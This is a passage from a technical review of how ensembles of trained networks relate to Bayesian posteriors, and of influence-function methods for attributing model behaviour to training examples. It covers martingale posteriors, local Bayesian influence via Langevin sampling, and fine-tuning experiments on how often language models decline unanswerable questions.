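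Resampling with noise from the model avoids losing examples. In *A Variational View on Bootstrap Ensembles as Bayesian Inference* (Milios, Michiardi and Filippone, 2020), each network keeps every input but trains on slightly different outputs.

1. Add random noise to each observed output, with the variance that the model assumes.
2. Draw a set of weights from the prior.
3. Start training from those weights, with a penalty that pulls the network towards them instead of towards zero.
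4. Repeat with new noise and a new draw from the prior.

For linear regression with normal noise and a normal prior, the refits follow the posterior exactly. The simplest case is estimating a mean from $n$ measurements with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and prior variance $\alpha^2$. The posterior precision is $A = n/\sigma^2 + 1/\alpha^2$, and each refit is a numerator divided by $A$. The noise in the outputs contributes $n/\sigma^2$ to the numerator's variance, and the draw from the prior contributes $1/\alpha^2$, for a total of $A$. The refits therefore have variance $A/A^2 = 1/A$, which is the posterior variance.

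The argument is weaker for networks. Milios and colleagues show that a small training step should not move the ensemble further from the posterior when the second derivatives of the network's output with respect to each weight add up to zero. This condition holds almost everywhere for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The result does not guarantee that the ensemble ends at the posterior, because it only concerns whether each step moves the ensemble further away.

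They also compared ensembles of single-layer networks with a stochastic-gradient sampler on nine regression datasets. The ensembles gave the test data a higher average log probability on seven of them, although many of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. This supports ensembles as a practical alternative to that sampler, but it is weaker evidence that they match the posterior, because different distributions can predict equally well.

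### How often training finds each solution

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) makes the most direct comparison between networks trained from different seeds and a posterior. It avoids the problem of equivalent weights by counting two networks as the same solution if they give the same labels to 100 test images.

In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks with different seeds to classify 10,000 handwritten digits as odd or even. They stopped training each network when it first classified every training image correctly. For the Bayesian comparison, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions. Networks with random weights approach this distribution as their layers become wider.

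There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible lists of labels. A few tens of them accounted for 90% of the trained networks, and these were also the most probable under the posterior. Both samples contained 913 of the same lists, which accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. The average error on the test images was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the Bayesian draws.

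For the most common solutions, the training frequency and the posterior probability typically differed by less than a factor of ten. A factor of ten is very close when the average solution has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, but it is a loose standard for measuring uncertainty, because probabilities of 2% and 15% would count as a match. Changing the optimiser or the batch size measurably changed the frequencies.

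This experiment used fixed data, so it concerns plain ensembles and not the bootstrap. It suggests that the networks' built-in preference for some functions largely determines which solutions training finds. A posterior includes the same preference through its prior.

### Sampling the network posterior

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) compared ensembles with draws from the posterior over the networks' weights. It sampled this posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method that follows gradients to make long moves through the parameter space. Each step used the whole training set, which brings the draws closer to the true posterior but requires far too much computation for routine use.

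Deep ensembles predicted well, but their predictive distributions differed from those of the sampled posterior. This does not contradict the results of Mingard and colleagues, who compared only the final labels on small two-class problems and used very wide networks as an approximation. Two methods can choose the same label in most cases and still assign it different probabilities.

The sampled posterior did not always perform better, either. It detected inputs unlike the training data well, but predicted surprisingly poorly when the kind of data changed. Earlier studies had also found that "cold" posteriors, which are made narrower by raising the posterior density to a power greater than 1, sometimes predicted better than the ordinary posterior. A difference between an ensemble and the posterior is therefore not necessarily a fault in the ensemble.

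A more recent approach combines the two by giving each ensemble member a local posterior, a distribution over weights near one trained solution. The combined distribution then covers several solutions and the region around each. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that this brought no general advantage in large ensembles. On data like the training data, plain ensembles performed as well or better once they had enough members. One explanation is that many separate solutions already provide most of the useful disagreement, so varying the weights around each adds little. This result concerns prediction quality and does not show which method is closer to the full posterior.

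### Simulating new data with a good algorithm

Wang and Holmes's approach, by contrast, does not require specifying a prior over the weights. They reason that a widely used algorithm has usually performed well on many similar tasks. If those tasks are like random draws from some distribution, and no other algorithm would do much better on average, then the algorithm is nearly Bayes-optimal for that distribution. The task distribution then acts as an implicit prior.

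The algorithm serves as the predictive rule for a martingale posterior. Each run retrains the model on the enlarged dataset after every batch of simulated points, starting from the current parameters. The final models from several runs form an ensemble.

Unlike a parametric bootstrap, this keeps all the real data in every refit. Wang and Holmes prove that, for simplified algorithms that process one point at a time, the resulting distribution is close to the posterior under the unknown distribution of tasks. The average distance between the two is small relative to the posterior's width. They assume that the algorithm is stable and nearly optimal, and that the simulated data don't make its parameters drift on average.

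The theorem does not cover practical deep networks. Their training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so retraining on the old data would continue to fit that data. Wang and Holmes therefore replace the loss on the old points with a penalty for moving away from the previous predictions. With squared error, the penalty is the squared distance between the old and new predictions. The simulation also needs new inputs, and in their classification experiments they obtained these by resampling the observed inputs.

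The method predicted better than both kinds of ensemble in most comparisons. On nine regression datasets, four methods for fitting Gaussian processes had the following average ranks for prediction error.

| Method | 75 data points | 300 data points |
|---|---|---|
| Single fit | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Plain ensemble | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Simulated new data | 1.4 | 1.1 |

It also beat the bootstrap on average across 30 classification datasets, both with boosted decision trees and with a system that automatically combines trees and networks. In the diffusion-model simulations, it had the best average rank for accuracy and generally the best coverage.

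The assumption about tasks is the weak point. An image classifier's record on photographs is weak evidence that it is optimal for medical scans, and an algorithm that suits its usual tasks but not the current one can give narrow intervals centered far from the true values. A conventional prior has the same weakness, but people can inspect it, whereas this prior is implicit in the algorithm's past performance.

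### Removing data when training is random

For a random training process, the effect of deleting an example is a change in a distribution. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define it that way. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of a measurement, such as the loss on one test example, over networks trained with different seeds. Let $\mu_{-k}$ be the same distribution after removing training example $k$. The distributional influence of the example is

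$$\Delta(\mu, \mu_{-k}),$$

where $\Delta$ is any chosen measure of difference. It can be the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

In a small regression with one input, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more across the retrained networks, so an analysis of means alone would have missed that point.

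Mlodozeniec and colleagues also ranked random subsets of two larger datasets, one on concrete strength and one of handwritten digits, by their influence on the mean and on the variance. The top 10% of subsets in the two rankings overlapped by 8% for concrete and 11% for digits. Unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%.

Retraining many networks without each example would be too expensive, so they estimate the change by differentiating through training. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the weights after step $t$ change as the weight on example $k$ decreases. With learning rate $\eta$, and averaging over batches, each training step updates it by approximately

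$$r_{t+1} = r_t - \eta\Big(H_t\, r_t - \frac{1}{n}\, g_k\Big),$$

where $H_t$ and $g_k$ are the average Hessian and the example's gradient at the current weights. This method is known as unrolled differentiation.

If training settles at a local minimum, the bracket approaches zero, so $Hr = g_k/n$. When $H$ has an inverse, this gives the familiar influence formula, with the sign for removing a point. When it does not, the solution is

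$$r = \frac{1}{n} H^{+} g_k + (\text{a movement in flat directions}),$$

where $H^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts $H$ in the curved directions and ignores the flat ones.

The derivation allows a non-convex loss and multiple minima. It assumes that the learning rate shrinks gradually, that training reaches local minima quickly enough, that the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions, and that the curvature in the other directions stays bounded away from zero.

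The model $y = ab + \text{noise}$ meets the condition on gradients because the gradient for measurement $i$ at a best-fitting pair, $-(y_i - 2)(b, a)$, is at right angles to the flat direction. The formula predicts that removing the measurement changes $ab$ by $-(y_i-2)/100$ at every such pair, although the changes in $a$ and $b$ themselves differ from pair to pair. For a measurement of 5, the predicted change is −0.0300 and the exact change is −0.0303.

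Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a second derivation based on a Boltzmann distribution, which makes weights exponentially less likely as their loss rises. As this distribution narrows onto the weights with the lowest loss, shifting each sampled set of weights by the example's influence on it becomes the best small adjustment for imitating the example's removal. This result assumes that the removed example has the same loss at every global minimum, so removing it favours none of them.

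That assumption points to a limitation of the formula, which moves each trained network only a short distance from its own solution. If removing data made training reach a different kind of solution more often, the formula would not show it.

### Evidence from retraining

In the concrete experiment, the formula's predictions and those of unrolled differentiation became more similar as training continued, reaching a correlation of about 90%. This supports the theorem, but it only compares two approximations. In the more demanding comparisons with actual retraining, influence functions correctly identified digits whose removal would reduce the variation between networks, but across the wider set of tests only unrolled differentiation adequately captured changes in variance.

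The experiments also help explain why earlier studies found that influence functions could not predict the effect of removing a single example. Removing one example from a large dataset has a tiny effect, which is hidden by the variation between seeds. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared individual networks, the correlation between predicted and actual results was close to zero, but it approached 90% when they averaged the results over hundreds of seeds.

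Suppose the standard deviation across seeds is 0.2 and removing an example changes the mean by 0.02. The difference between two averages of 100 networks then has a standard error of $0.2\sqrt{2/100} = 0.028$, which is larger than the effect. With 800 networks on each side, the standard error falls to 0.01. Failing to detect an influence in a few retraining runs is therefore weak evidence against the formula. But when seed variation is this large relative to the effect, the influence of one example is hard to verify and may have little practical importance.

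### Influences from a local posterior

The pseudoinverse of $H$ is too large to compute for most networks. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid it by using the covariance between losses that gives influences on a posterior average. Sampling a network's full posterior is impractical, so they use a local posterior around the trained weights $\hat\theta$:

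$$p_\gamma(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^n l_i(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta - \hat\theta\|^2\Big).$$

The second term keeps the draws near $\hat\theta$, and a larger $\gamma$ holds them closer. The local Bayesian influence of example $i$ on a quantity $q$ is

$$-\mathrm{Cov}_\gamma\big(l_i(\theta),\, q(\theta)\big).$$

If $q$ is the loss on a test example, a training example has a helpful influence when its loss and $q$ tend to rise and fall together near the trained solution.

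The draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise.

1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Record the loss on every training and test example of interest.
3. Choose a random batch of $m$ training examples and update the weights by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\frac{n\beta}{m}\sum_{k\in\text{batch}}\nabla l_k(\theta_t) + \gamma(\theta_t-\hat\theta)\Big) + \text{noise},$$

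   where $\epsilon$ is the step size and also the variance of the normal noise added to each weight.

4. Repeat the second and third steps, and run several independent chains.
5. Compute the covariances between the recorded losses and reverse their signs.

The number $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. It sets how strongly the data count, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the draws spread further.

Near a minimum, with $\beta = 1$, the leading term of the local Bayesian influence is

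$$-\nabla q^\top (nH + \gamma I)^{-1} g_i.$$

This is the damped influence function, which is a standard remedy when the Hessian has no inverse. The $\gamma$ term adds curvature in every direction. The covariance also includes effects of higher-order changes in the losses, which the damped formula leaves out.

A drawback of damping is that it makes the influences depend on differences in the weights that do not affect the prediction. For $ab$, the undamped influences are the same at the solutions (1.60, 1.25) and (4, 0.5). Localisation with $\gamma = 100$ reduces every influence to 80% of its undamped value at the first solution, but only to 94% at the second, where the loss is more curved.

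### Retraining tests of the local method

Kreer and colleagues tested the method on a network with about two million weights, trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. They retrained it on 100 random subsets of the data and used the influences to predict the losses on 10,000 test images. The linear datamodelling score is a rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

The main competitor was EK-FAC, an approximation that divides the Hessian by layer and represents each part with smaller matrices that are easier to invert. The local method scored within the margin of error of EK-FAC, doing slightly better with smaller training sets and slightly worse with larger ones. Both beat gradient similarity, which multiplies the examples' gradients together and ignores curvature.

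The experiment has two weaknesses. The networks used to compute the influences trained for eight passes through the data and the retrained networks for only one, so the retraining did not exactly repeat the original training. The scores also varied substantially when Kreer and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with five seeds, although the different methods' scores rose and fell together. The researchers suggest that the score may be unreliable, or that influence functions may not capture the true effect of individual examples.

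The local method did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, on random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts.

| Method | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Local Bayesian influence | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The 0.110 came from the best sampler settings found in a wide search, so an analyst without retraining results to guide the search might do worse. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling and expect better samplers to close it. Until they do, the advantage of including higher-order effects remains theoretical for language models.

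Which method is faster depends on the task. EK-FAC was about five times faster on the small image network. On the largest Pythia models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the local method was about a hundred times faster for a small set of texts, because EK-FAC first has to build its approximation of the Hessian. That setup time matters less when an analyst wants influences for many test examples. Retraining models of this size required too much computation, so the comparison does not show whether either method's influences were right.

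### Sampling bias, temperature and localisation

With unlimited exact draws, the covariances would be correct for the chosen local posterior. But Kreer and colleagues warn that local posteriors of neural networks are notoriously hard to sample and that the usual guarantees for the sampler may not apply. The draws can therefore be systematically biased, and running more chains with the same settings would not remove the bias.

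The inverse temperature and the localisation strength raise a different problem because they help define the local posterior, so changing them changes the quantity being estimated. Kreer and colleagues say there is no rigorous understanding of how to choose them. Their experiments used $n\beta$ from 10 to 2,000 and $\gamma$ from 300 to 50,000.

In the image experiment, the network had up to 47,500 training images, but $n\beta$ was 200, so the data had the weight of only 200 images. With $\gamma = 10{,}000$, the localisation outweighs the data in every direction where the average curvature is below $10{,}000/200 = 50$. In much flatter directions, the leading term is close to gradient similarity. The width of such a distribution cannot be used as the network's posterior uncertainty, but the relative sizes of the influences can still be useful.

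The settings may affect the sign of an influence. For a test image of a lemon, EK-FAC and the local method gave opposite signs for the influence of training images of oranges. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right at different levels of detail. Images of oranges may help a network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to distinguish a lemon from an orange. A sampler that explores a wider region could detect the first effect and miss the second.

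For the image network, the retraining scores were stable across a range of settings if the sampler discarded its first 100 draws and the recorded losses had settled. Checking that the losses have settled is therefore a sensible minimum. An analyst can also repeat the calculation with different values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$. If the ranking then changes substantially, it depends on the choice of local posterior as well as on the data.

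### Acting on influences in language models

Changing the weight of a high-influence example may not have the predicted effect. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four open-weight language models with one to seven billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that most influence whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They changed 2.5% of the fine-tuning data and retrained from the same starting model, with the examples in the same order.

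Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Tests with other weights showed no consistent relationship between the size of the change and its effect. Replacing the answers in the same examples worked much better. Training on answers that declined the question made the models decline more often, and training on answers that attempted it made them decline less often. These effects were substantially larger than those of rewriting randomly chosen examples.

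Luo and colleagues therefore found useful information in the rankings even though the predictions about the network's weights failed. The influence formula describes an infinitesimal change in an example's weight in the training loss, whereas deleting the example is a large change and rewriting it replaces its gradient altogether. Keeping the examples in a fixed order rules out reshuffling as the cause of the differences between runs. But this tests only one order, and averaging over several could reveal effects on the network's weights that are too small to see in a single run.
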